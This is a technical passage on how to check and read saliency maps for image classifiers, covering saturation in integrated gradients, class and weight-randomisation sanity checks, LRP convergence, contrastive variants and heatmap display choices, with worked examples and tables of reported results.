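How often trained image classifiers saturate seems to depend on the network and the data. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled images between black and full brightness and found that most of them had saturated an Inception network by 20% brightness. This happened even for images with a final score well below 1, and the intermediate layers saturated too. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients and gradient × input performed about equally well on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation was uncommon there.

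Integrated gradients averages gradients over both the steep and flat parts of the curve. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the flat part using 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its change and computed a separate map for each part.

| Network | Share of the path before the split | Size of the later map relative to the earlier one | Similarity of the full map to the earlier map | Similarity to the later map |
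|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A map's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and the similarity of two maps is their cosine, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. The part of the path that accounts for only 10% of the change in the logit dominates the map.

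A gradient map from a saturated part of the path can still be full of large values, because the logit can be flat without every derivative being zero. If brightening one pixel raises the logit by 5 and brightening another lowers it by 5, brightening both leaves the logit unchanged, but both pixels get large values in the map.

Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the path before the split. The resulting maps changed less than the full-path maps when they added a little noise to the image. They also showed a wider gap between the effects of deleting the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels. On Inception-v3 the gap was 0.284, against 0.249 for the full path, and the gains on the other two networks were smaller. The deletion test may favour the shorter path, because deleting pixels moves the image towards the same all-zero baseline that the path uses.

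*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) instead weights each gradient by how fast the logit is changing at that point of the path. The paper reports better insertion and deletion results than both earlier versions on three ImageNet networks. To limit computation, the method concentrates its steps where the logit changes fastest. But with the formula as written, the values no longer add up to the change in the output. For f at x = 2, the method gives 2 instead of 1.

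### Signs of saturation and the cost of a baseline

A user can look for saturation with a few inexpensive checks:

1. Move the image in steps from a baseline to its original form and plot the chosen logit. A curve that flattens well before the end is a sign of saturation. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the size of the gradient as well.
2. Multiply each derivative at the original image by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, and add up the products. The total is the slope of that curve at its end. If it is far below the change in the logit, the gradient is missing much of the evidence. For tanh(5), the two numbers are 0.0009 and 0.9999.
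3. Cover blank areas of the map with the baseline, first one at a time and then several together. If the score falls, the map has hidden evidence.
4. In an LRP map, record how much relevance stays on the biases. In the example f, it is all of it.

None of these checks is enough by itself. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, the gradient misses x₂ completely, but only the third check detects this. The curve in the first check is a straight line, and both numbers in the second are 1.

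If the checks suggest saturation, integrated gradients is a good method to try next for a pixel map, preferably alongside the version that stops at the split. DeepLIFT takes less compute, which helps when mapping many images. For Grad-CAM, the user can choose a layer with only linear steps above it or measure the effect of removing channels.

These remedies require a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the result. In the example f, a baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 1, but a baseline of 1.5 gives 0 because f has already reached its ceiling there. A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, as gradient × input does. The software's default baseline of all zeros may not be black, and in Miglani and colleagues' case it was grey.

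Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score is zero, and a map that used it as the baseline would include traces of the microscope. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequency of each letter as the baseline or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the training average, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. Averaging over ten baselines with 50 steps each takes 500 gradient computations per image, but it shows which parts of the map persist when the baseline changes.

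## Checking that the map depends on the class and on the trained weights

A map can avoid saturation and still look nearly the same for every class. It can even look nearly the same after replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers. Users can detect both faults by recomputing the map, once for a different target class and once with random weights.

### Changing the target class

The first check uses an image that contains objects of two classes. It compares the maps for those classes and for a third class unrelated to the image, with all other settings unchanged. The maps are scaled to the same magnitude before one is subtracted from another, because gradients can differ in size between classes. Eriksson and colleagues found that gradients tend to grow with the logit, which made the values for a dominant class about three to four times as large as the others.

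Selvaraju and colleagues ran a version of this check with people. They used AlexNet and VGG-16 to make maps for each category in photographs with exactly two labelled categories, then asked 43 crowdworkers which of the two a map showed. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and four kinds of map, with nine answers for each. Workers chose the right category 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 44.44% with guided backpropagation, and 53.33% with deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation.

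Guessing would give about 50%, so the guided-backpropagation maps gave workers no usable information about the class, and Guided Grad-CAM helped only moderately. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided-backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so the improvement must come from the Grad-CAM map, but the study did not test Grad-CAM alone. The study also measured what people could recognise, not faithfulness.

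Selvaraju and colleagues also made imperceptible changes to an image of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues call this robustness. It is useful for finding objects, but a map that still highlights the dog does little to explain why the network missed it.

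Grad-CAM separates similar classes less well than it separates a dog from a cat. Eriksson and colleagues compared maps for the two most probable species in bird photographs and found that the maps differed mostly in intensity. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network gave a photograph a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Blurring the regions that counted against the albatross in its Grad-CAM map lowered the albatross's probability to below 0.05, when it should have raised it.

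LRP with the z⁺-rule fails the class check most clearly. Gu and colleagues tested it on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, applying the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first, where they used the zᴮ-rule. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth map for ten classes together, drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. For photographs containing both a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" map and the "elephant" map each highlighted both animals.

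### Why maps from positive-only rules converge

Under the z⁺-rule, the share of a unit's relevance that goes to each input depends on the activations and weights, but not on the target class. Changing the class changes only the relevance at the output, and repeated redistribution gradually removes that difference.

Suppose that each layer has two units, and that each unit sends 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.4 to the other one. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another class starts with all of it on the second:

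| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference at the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.008 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After ten layers it would be about one ten-millionth of its original size, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

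In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove a general version of this result. They write each layer's redistribution of relevance as a matrix with no negative entries, so passing relevance through several layers multiplies their matrices. If the matrices approach a limit, the product converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, so the choice of class can change only the pattern's scale or sign. The proof excludes limits in which a unit sends out no relevance or two units send theirs to entirely separate inputs.

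The proof uses simple geometry. Each unit distributes its relevance to the layer below in a pattern, and the relevance arriving at that layer is a mixture of these patterns. When all the proportions are non-negative, the mixture lies between the patterns, so the range of possible outcomes narrows at every layer. In simulations, it narrowed exponentially fast.

Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly than fully connected ones because each filter covers only a small area. With 1-by-1 filters, relevance never moves between positions, so the patterns converge separately at each one. Overlapping 3-by-3 filters spread relevance to neighboring positions. The last feature maps in ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 cells, so a few 3-by-3 layers are enough to mix relevance across most of the image.

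A real network has finitely many layers, and these need not converge, so the theorem alone does not establish how similar its maps will be. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect on 200 images. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, propagated it to the input, and repeated this with different random numbers. For most of the modified rules, the resulting maps reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. For the z⁺-rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

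They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. SSIM compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. Rules that converge scored very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their maps changed with the class but were still similar.

| Method | Does it use negative shares? | Result |
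|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule, gradient × input | Yes | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Does not converge |
| z⁺-rule, deep Taylor decomposition | No | Converges |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | Yes | Still converges |
| αβ-rule, α = 5 | Yes | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of basic and αβ-rules | Depends on the layer | Converges locally on VGG-16 and across the image on ResNet-50 |

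Negative shares can stop the convergence. If the two shares in the example were 1.6 and −0.6, they would still add to 1, but each layer would multiply the difference by 2.2. After three layers, the first class would have (5.82, −4.82) and the second class the reverse. Negative shares therefore keep the classes distinct but also amplify noise, as the basic rule does. Sixt and colleagues found the same trade-off in the αβ-rule, which stopped converging only at values of α and β that made the maps rather noisy. The γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows, so a large γ should restore the convergence.

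DeepLIFT separates positive and negative relevance but lets each affect the other when relevance passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM avoid the problem because they use the true derivative. Guided backpropagation drops negative values during the backward pass, so it is not a fixed matrix product and its insensitivity has a different cause.

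Gu and colleagues had instead attributed the identical maps to the paths relevance can take. Relevance passes only through active ReLUs and the maximum in each pooling cell, which are the same for every class, so it always reaches the same pixels. This is also true of the basic rule, but its maps do change with the class. The identical maps must therefore result from how the rule that produces them divides relevance among those pixels.

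The composite maps recommended for real networks keep some coarse class information. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers use the basic rule, so the target class determines how much relevance each region of the last feature maps receives. The αβ-rule in the layers below then fills each region with nearly the same detail whatever the class. A user can therefore compare the relevance of two large regions, but details such as fur or the outline of an ear are not good evidence for one class over another. In ResNet-50, a single linear layer follows the global average pooling, and the composite did not prevent the maps for different classes from converging across the image.

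Researchers could easily miss the problem on common image datasets because most pictures contain objects of only one class. Sixt and colleagues add that it may do little harm in some applications. For example, a map of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan might need to show only local signs of damage, since there is no competing object to separate them from.

### Contrastive versions of LRP

Gu and colleagues tried to recover the differences between classes by subtraction. Their contrastive LRP computes the usual map R and a second map for everything except the target class:

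CLRP = max(0, R − R_other)

In CLRP1, the second map starts with the target class's score divided equally among all the other classes. In CLRP2, it starts from the target class, as the first map does, but with the signs of that class's last-layer weights reversed. The z⁺-rule then assigns relevance to the features that lowered the target's score, which it would otherwise leave out.

In the two-unit example, subtracting the second class's map from the first's leaves (0.008, −0.008), and the final step gives (0.008, 0), which highlights the correct unit. Sixt and colleagues object that the convergence remains. The example illustrates their point, because rescaling for display turns a difference of less than 1% of the relevance into a clean heatmap. In a deeper network, that difference could be mostly rounding error.

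Both contrastive versions highlighted only the target animal in photographs of zebras and elephants. To compare the maps numerically, Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured the average drop in the correct class's activation across 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Map used to choose the patch | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
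| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP with the z⁺-rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain over ordinary LRP was 25 to 29% on AlexNet but only 4 to 5% on VGG16, where guided backpropagation did best. Crowdworkers had failed to identify which category guided backpropagation's maps showed, so a good score on this test evidently depends more on finding the main object than on separating classes.

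CLRP2 can also explain a single unit inside the network. On a photograph of a toyshop, ordinary LRP gave nearly identical maps for eight units of VGG16's first fully connected layer, while CLRP2 highlighted a lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. Covering the patch chosen for a unit usually lowered that unit's activation more than covering the patches chosen for the other units.

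Gu and colleagues report several failures. Some maps differed between classes without being meaningful to a person, and similar classes still received similar maps. They left GoogLeNet out of the numerical tests because the zeros that its convolutional layers add around the edges of an image distorted the maps so badly.

Iwana and colleagues' Softmax-gradient LRP changes the weight of each competing class because it starts from the softmax derivatives, p(1 − p) for the target class and −p·q for each competitor, where p and q are their respective probabilities. For example, a network with 1,000 classes might give "zebra", whose logit is S, a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.3 and the remaining classes 0.1 in total.

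| Method | Starting relevance of zebra | Elephant | Other 998 classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | S | 0 | 0 |
| CLRP1 | S | −0.001 S | −0.999 S |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

CLRP1 subtracts roughly the average map of all the other classes. Subtracting such an average changes Grad-CAM maps very little, but under the z⁺-rule all the maps share one dominant pattern, so the subtraction removes most of it. The softmax version also removes what is specific to the elephant.

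Wang and Wang object that using a derivative as the starting relevance lacks a good justification. They are right for the basic LRP rule, because obtaining gradient × input for the probability requires multiplying each derivative by its class's logit before the backward pass. In the small network, class b should get 0.105 × (−6, 8) = (−0.63, 0.84), but the starting values of Iwana and colleagues give (−0.56, 0.56).

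For the z⁺-rule, however, there is a good reason to leave the logits out: the starting values Iwana and colleagues use add up to zero, so the pattern that all classes share cancels. If the two classes in the two-unit example instead started with 3 and −1, which add up to 2, the result after three layers would be (1.016, 0.984), almost entirely the shared pattern again.

Iwana and colleagues tested their method on VGG16 by covering a patch 1 to 9 pixels wide around each map's highest point. For the correct class, their method lowered the probability more than ordinary LRP or contrastive LRP at every patch size, although Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better from 5 pixels upwards. They then repeated the test for the second most probable class, which is often a less prominent object. This second test is a better test of class discrimination because finding the main object is not enough to do well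 in it. Their method did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than contrastive LRP. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised the second class's probability, which suggests that the patch usually lay on the main object.

The method did poorly on objects that filled the whole image and on minor parts of a scene, such as chocolate sauce, where the competing classes outweighed the target. Like the other LRP versions, it produced very sparse maps for InceptionV3.

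### Contrasting Grad-CAM maps

The weighted contrast that Wang and Wang derive for gradients also works for Grad-CAM maps. If φ_t is the map for the target class, the contrastive map is

φ_t − Σ_s α_s × φ_s

where the weights α_s are the same q/(1 − p) as for gradients. The user can get this map, up to a constant, by starting from the target's probability and leaving out the final ReLU.

Eriksson and colleagues measured the gain with a VGG-16 network for 200 bird species. They used images in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions where a map was positive, or everything except the regions where it was negative, and blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map. They then measured each class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes.

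| Class and regions left sharp | Before blurring | Grad-CAM from the logit | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive regions | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative regions | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive regions | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative regions | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The last row shows the weakness of the plain map. Keeping only the regions that this map marked as evidence against the second class raised that class's share from 0.288 to 0.402. Part of the rise may come from the blurring, which removes evidence for both classes and can push their shares towards one half. But the test of the contrastive map used the same blurring, and keeping only that map's negative regions lowered the share.

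Eriksson and colleagues note that these gains are unsurprising, because the test measures probability and the contrastive map starts from probability. They also found little benefit when one class dominated. For images where the second class's probability was below 0.1, the positive regions of the two maps preserved the top class about equally well, with shares of 0.981 for plain Grad-CAM and 0.979 for the contrastive version. The contrastive map was better only at finding negative regions, which left the top class with a share of 0.351 instead of 0.442.

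Their heatmaps also had much larger negative areas than those in the original paper, which did not describe its plotting method. FullGrad, a related method that includes the contribution of biases, produced only negative values after they adapted it, so they had to normalise the maps to see any contrast.

### Randomising the trained weights

The second check asks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced it in this form:

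1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random starting values and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Continue downwards, randomising one more layer each time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. This helps show which layers a map depends on. They also shuffled the training labels, trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, and compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

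"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights or the training labels were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however many layers were randomized. On an X-ray of a hand, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a network trained to estimate a child's age as for one with entirely random weights.

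Guided backpropagation can still produce a convincing picture from a random network because of how convolutions work. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. They all behave alike in a uniform area, but the pattern changes at an edge, so the map outlines objects even though the network is untrained. Some maps from real networks looked strikingly similar to the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model.

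Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the guided-backpropagation code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The claim that the maps never change when weights are randomized is therefore too strong. In corrected code, however, the maps stayed the same when only the last layer was randomized, and a method that does not depend on the last layer cannot fully explain a classification.

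Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP on VGG-16. With the z⁺-rule, the maps kept an SSIM close to 1 even with some convolutional layers randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so the team also compared each original map with the negative of the new one. The composite maps changed, but mostly in how bright each region was.

### How the measure of similarity affects the result

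Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the bird in the maps. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomised model stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the pixel values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them.

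An example shows how the two figures can differ so much. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 80 are black, with a value of zero. Gradient × input is zero at those 80 pixels for any network. Suppose also that the other 20 values in the map are unrelated between the trained and the random network, and that half of them are negative in each. If we ignore the signs, the rank correlation between the two maps is still about 0.98, because both maps rank the same 80 pixels last. If we include the signs, the expected correlation is zero.

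The choice of measure also affects the result for Grad-CAM, which passed because of its rank correlations. On SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and contain large empty areas. Another is that randomising the layers above the chosen one leaves that layer's feature maps unchanged. If most channels respond to the bird, many random combinations of them will still highlight the bird. The maps then still reflect what the remaining trained layers respond to, but they no longer explain a meaningful class score.

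*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test also depends on the images used. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The paper therefore combined two objects in each image and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

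This result is compatible with the failures of guided backpropagation described above. Guided backpropagation depends on a network's early layers, which can differ between networks trained for different tasks. Its maps can therefore show which kind of object a network has learned to detect and still be nearly the same for two classes of one network.

Randomising the weights can also change a map for reasons unrelated to the original map's accuracy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. However, it suggests that randomising may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. The white-noise gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues found in an untrained deep network support this. A gradient map from such a network would differ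 from almost any other map, so the difference may be little evidence that the original was accurate.

Researchers still use the test but disagree about what it means. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its model layer by layer, found low similarity to the original maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions were what the model used, which is more than the test can show. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain why the maps of guided backpropagation and similar methods barely change under randomisation. It argues that these maps represent the input information used in a decision instead of scoring each input's importance, and notes that such methods have helped to detect misleading correlations in training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list failing this kind of check as the typical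 fault of methods that modify the backward pass, and give guided backpropagation as their example.

### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A failed weight check is strong evidence against using a map to debug a model, provided the failure appears on a measure that includes the signs of the map's values and on images with more than one object. If the map stays the same after the output layer's weights are randomized, it cannot reveal a mistake in that layer.

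Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Reversing the sign of every value in a gradient map would turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, yet the reversed map would pass as well as the original. So would a picture of random dots generated from the network's weights, since new weights would produce new dots. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the checks to rule methods out before use. A method that passes still needs a test of whether its map predicts what the network does.

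In the class check, two maps may be similar because the network uses the same feature for both classes, such as the wing for both an albatross and a fulmar. Covering the shared region and measuring both logits tests this. If both fall by about the same amount, the similarity is probably correct, and a map of the difference between the two logits will show what separates the classes. If only one falls, the maps omit a difference that the network uses. If the maps are also identical for a class unrelated to the image, this suggests that the propagation rule is causing the similarity, and the computation needs repeating with the basic rule or gradient × input before the maps can support any conclusion about the network.

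## Reading the output: resolution, sign and scale

For a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, the gradient and LRP maps of VGG-16 each start as 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A Grad-CAM map at the last convolutional layer has 196. Software turns all three into heatmaps of the same size, and readers can't tell from a heatmap alone how many numbers it was made from, whether any were negative, or what value a bright spot represents.

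### What each method returns

| Method | Shape for VGG-16 | Sign | Unit | Do the values add up to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 224 × 224 × 3 | Both signs | Change in score per unit of pixel value | No |
| Gradient × input | 224 × 224 × 3 | Both signs | Score | In a ReLU network without biases |
| LRP | 224 × 224 × 3 | Both signs; under the z⁺-rule, only the sign of the score | Score | If the rules conserve relevance and the biases keep none |
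| Grad-CAM | 14 × 14 | Both signs before the final ReLU, none below zero after it | Score, distorted by the averaging | Before the ReLU and apart from the bias, if only average pooling and one linear layer follow |
| HiResCAM | 14 × 14 | As for Grad-CAM | Score | Before the ReLU and apart from the bias, if one linear layer follows |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 224 × 224 × 3 | Both signs | No useful unit | No |

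The size of a derivative depends on how the input encodes colour. If we rescale the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 and multiply the first layer's weights by 255 to compensate, the network makes the same predictions, but every derivative becomes 255 times as large. Gradient × input stays the same because the input shrinks by the same factor.

LRP values summed over a region are easy to misread as percentages. Under the basic rule, position 2 of the small network has a relevance of 4 for class b, which is 133% of the score of 3, and position 1 has a share of −33%. For class a, whose score is 1, the shares are 500% and −400%. Reporting the relevance itself next to the score is safer.

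The meaning of LRP values also depends on what an output of zero means. Bach and colleagues designed LRP for a classifier that is undecided at zero, and they suggest subtracting 0.5 from probabilities first. In a network with 1,000 classes, a logit of zero does not mean that the network is undecided, so an input's share of the logit is not its share of the decision. If the target is the difference between two logits, zero means a tie, and the values measure how much each input contributes to the choice between those two classes.

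### Cells, pixels and outlines

Each cell of the 14-by-14 grid covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, but its value depends on a much larger area. After VGG-16's fourth pooling layer, a unit depends on an area 100 pixels wide, and each of the three convolutions that follow adds 32 pixels to that width by reaching one cell further on both sides. A unit in the last convolutional layer therefore depends on up to 196 by 196 pixels, or 77% of the image. Pixels near the centre of that area reach the unit through more paths and usually matter more, but the evidence behind a bright cell may still lie outside its block.

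Software interpolates between the grid's cells to lay the grid over the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, and *LibraGrad* (2024) uses bicubic, which is smoother. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 0 and 1. Linear interpolation draws a 16-pixel ramp between their centres. A threshold at half the maximum puts the edge 8 pixels from the centre of the 0 cell, and a threshold at 15%, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for drawing boxes around objects, puts it 2.4 pixels away. Neither position is determined by where the object ends. Drawing the cells as plain squares looks cruder but shows the true resolution.

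Gradient maps have a value for every pixel, but they don't reliably outline objects. Simonyan and colleagues expected their maps to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. So they took pixels above the 95th percentile as samples of the object's colours and pixels below the 30th as samples of the background, then used a segmentation algorithm to find the rest of the object. The outlines came largely from the colours in the photograph. Their published maps are also averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so a map from a single backward pass may look different.

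### Reducing three colour values to one

A heatmap shows one value per pixel, so the software must combine the values from the three colour channels. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this for networks that detect damaged barley grains. The table applies these methods, along with the plain sum, to class b of the small network. The gradient for class b is (−1, 1) at position 1 and (1, 1) at position 2. The corresponding gradient × input values, which equal basic LRP, are (−2, 1) and (1, 3).

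| Reduction | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Mean | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Maximum | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Maximum magnitude | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Root mean square | (1, 1) | (1.58, 2.24) |

In the right-hand column, only the sum keeps the total of 3 and shows correctly that position 1 lowers the score by 1. The mean keeps the sign but halves the values. The maximum magnitude makes position 1 look two thirds as important as position 2, and a viewer would probably take position 1 for evidence in favour of b. The plain maximum appears to preserve the sign, but it also makes position 1 look like evidence for b.

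At position 1, the gradient's sum is 0, so raising red and green together would leave b's score unchanged, but its magnitude is 1 because changing one of them alone would change the score. Simonyan and colleagues' choice of maximum magnitude is therefore reasonable for measuring sensitivity but wrong for mapping contributions.

Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer gradient maps of ImageNet photographs, while the sign was informative for handwritten digits. Digits in their data are always white on black, so a positive derivative consistently supports the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives and a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. This argument applies to gradients but not to contributions, whose sign already takes the pixel's value into account.

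The map also depends on whether the software drops negative values before or after summing the channels. For b, the gradient × input map is (1, 4) if it drops them before summing and (0, 4) if it drops them afterwards.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative area in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019). Some negative pixels lie right beside positive ones, probably on opposite sides of an edge the network detects, and mostly add clutter. In other places a whole feature is negative, which means it counts against the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if they prove redundant.

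### Normalisation and colour

Many programs use min–max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value in a map and divides by the range. It turns the two-position maps (−1, 4), (0, 4) and (1, 4) into the same picture, (0, 1). Position 1 is black in all three, although it counts against the class in the first, has no effect in the second and supports the class in the third. Dividing by the largest magnitude instead gives (−0.25, 1), (0, 1) and (0.25, 1), which keeps zero at zero.

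Either kind of scaling discards the total. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged this when they scaled their maps from −1 to 1, but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the pictures. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already printed the sum of the raw values under each of their maps of handwritten digits. As they randomised more of the network's layers, the sum fell towards zero, but the pictures didn't show this because each one still used the full range of brightness.

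A few extreme values can also make the rest of a map too faint to see. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues mapped the evidence for "fireboat" in a photograph, making brightness proportional to attribution. Viewers could see only about the 500 strongest pixels, which held 7.7% of the total magnitude. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, about 150,000 of a million pixels had to be visible to cover 80% of the total. The usual remedy, which Smilkov and colleagues also recommend, is to cap values at the 99th percentile. In the fireboat map, the faintest pixel needed to cover 75% of the attribution had a brightness of about 10 out of 255 before capping and about 50 after. However, capping makes the strongest 1% of pixels all look the same.

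Viewers may prefer a map that highlights less. In the same paper, ophthalmologists compared two displays of identical attributions for 87 retinal photographs and preferred the proportional version to the capped one by about two to one. The proportional version more often missed important features, while the capped version more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The cap was at the 95th percentile, stricter than in the fireboat example, and the study measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy. A highlight that is irrelevant to diagnosis can also be the most useful part of a map. One capped map highlighted a notch in the photograph that is not a sign of eye disease, and the paper suggests that the network may have learned to associate certain cameras with certain stages of the disease.

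When each map has its own scale, brightness can't be compared between maps. A map with a maximum of 0.02 and a map with a maximum of 2 both reach the brightest colour. Tětková and colleagues solve this by dividing all the maps from one method by the same number, the 99th percentile of the whole set. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also takes its percentiles from a whole set of maps, and uses them to decide which areas to hide and which to show in full. On a shared scale, some maps will look almost blank because their values are small.

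Maps from different methods can't share a scale because their units differ. To average maps from several methods, Tětková and colleagues first transform the values in each map to a normal distribution with a mean of zero. This preserves the ranking of the pixels but moves zero to the middle-ranked pixel, so a negative value no longer means evidence against the class. To compare a pixel map fairly with a Grad-CAM map, both must also be computed at the same depth and smoothed equally.

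The meaning of a colour varies between maps. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. Tětková and colleagues use red for negative values and green for positive ones. The opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper uses red for high values in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue for evidence in favour of the class in the occlusion maps beside them. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for weather models, sensibly defaults to a two-sided colour scale centred on zero for signed maps and a one-sided scale for maps without negative values.

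### Guided Grad-CAM as a product

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to add detail. In their example, the Grad-CAM map located a cat but was too coarse to show why the network called it a "tiger cat". The Guided Grad-CAM map highlighted its stripes and pointed ears.

The detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly differ between classes. A Grad-CAM map for any other class that covered the cat would bring out much the same stripes, so the stripes are not good evidence that the network used them to choose "tiger cat". Draelos and Carin cite supporting evidence from Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

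The product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps is zero wherever either map is zero, so it omits whatever either method misses. If Grad-CAM's averaging highlights an area the network did not use, guided backpropagation can fill that area with sharp edges and make the error more convincing.

For class b of the small network, the Grad-CAM map is (1, 2) and guided backpropagation gives (0, 0, 1, 1), so their product is (0, 0, 2, 2). In the product, position 1 looks irrelevant, although it counts against b. Red and green at position 2 get equal values, although green contributes three times as much. The product helped crowdworkers tell two classes apart, but someone debugging a model will learn more from separate maps of the region and the pixels.

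### Matching the output to the question

| Question | Suitable output | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Which region supports the class? | HiResCAM, or Grad-CAM where the two are equal | Locates cells, not outlines |
| Which pixels would move the score most if they changed slightly? | Gradient magnitude | Omits the direction of the change and misses saturated features |
| What counts against the class? | Gradient × input, LRP with a signed rule, or HiResCAM without the final ReLU | A sum over channels or features can cancel |
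| How much of the score comes from this region? | LRP with a conserving rule, summed over the region | Depends on the rule, and may differ from the effect of removing the region |

### What to report with a published map

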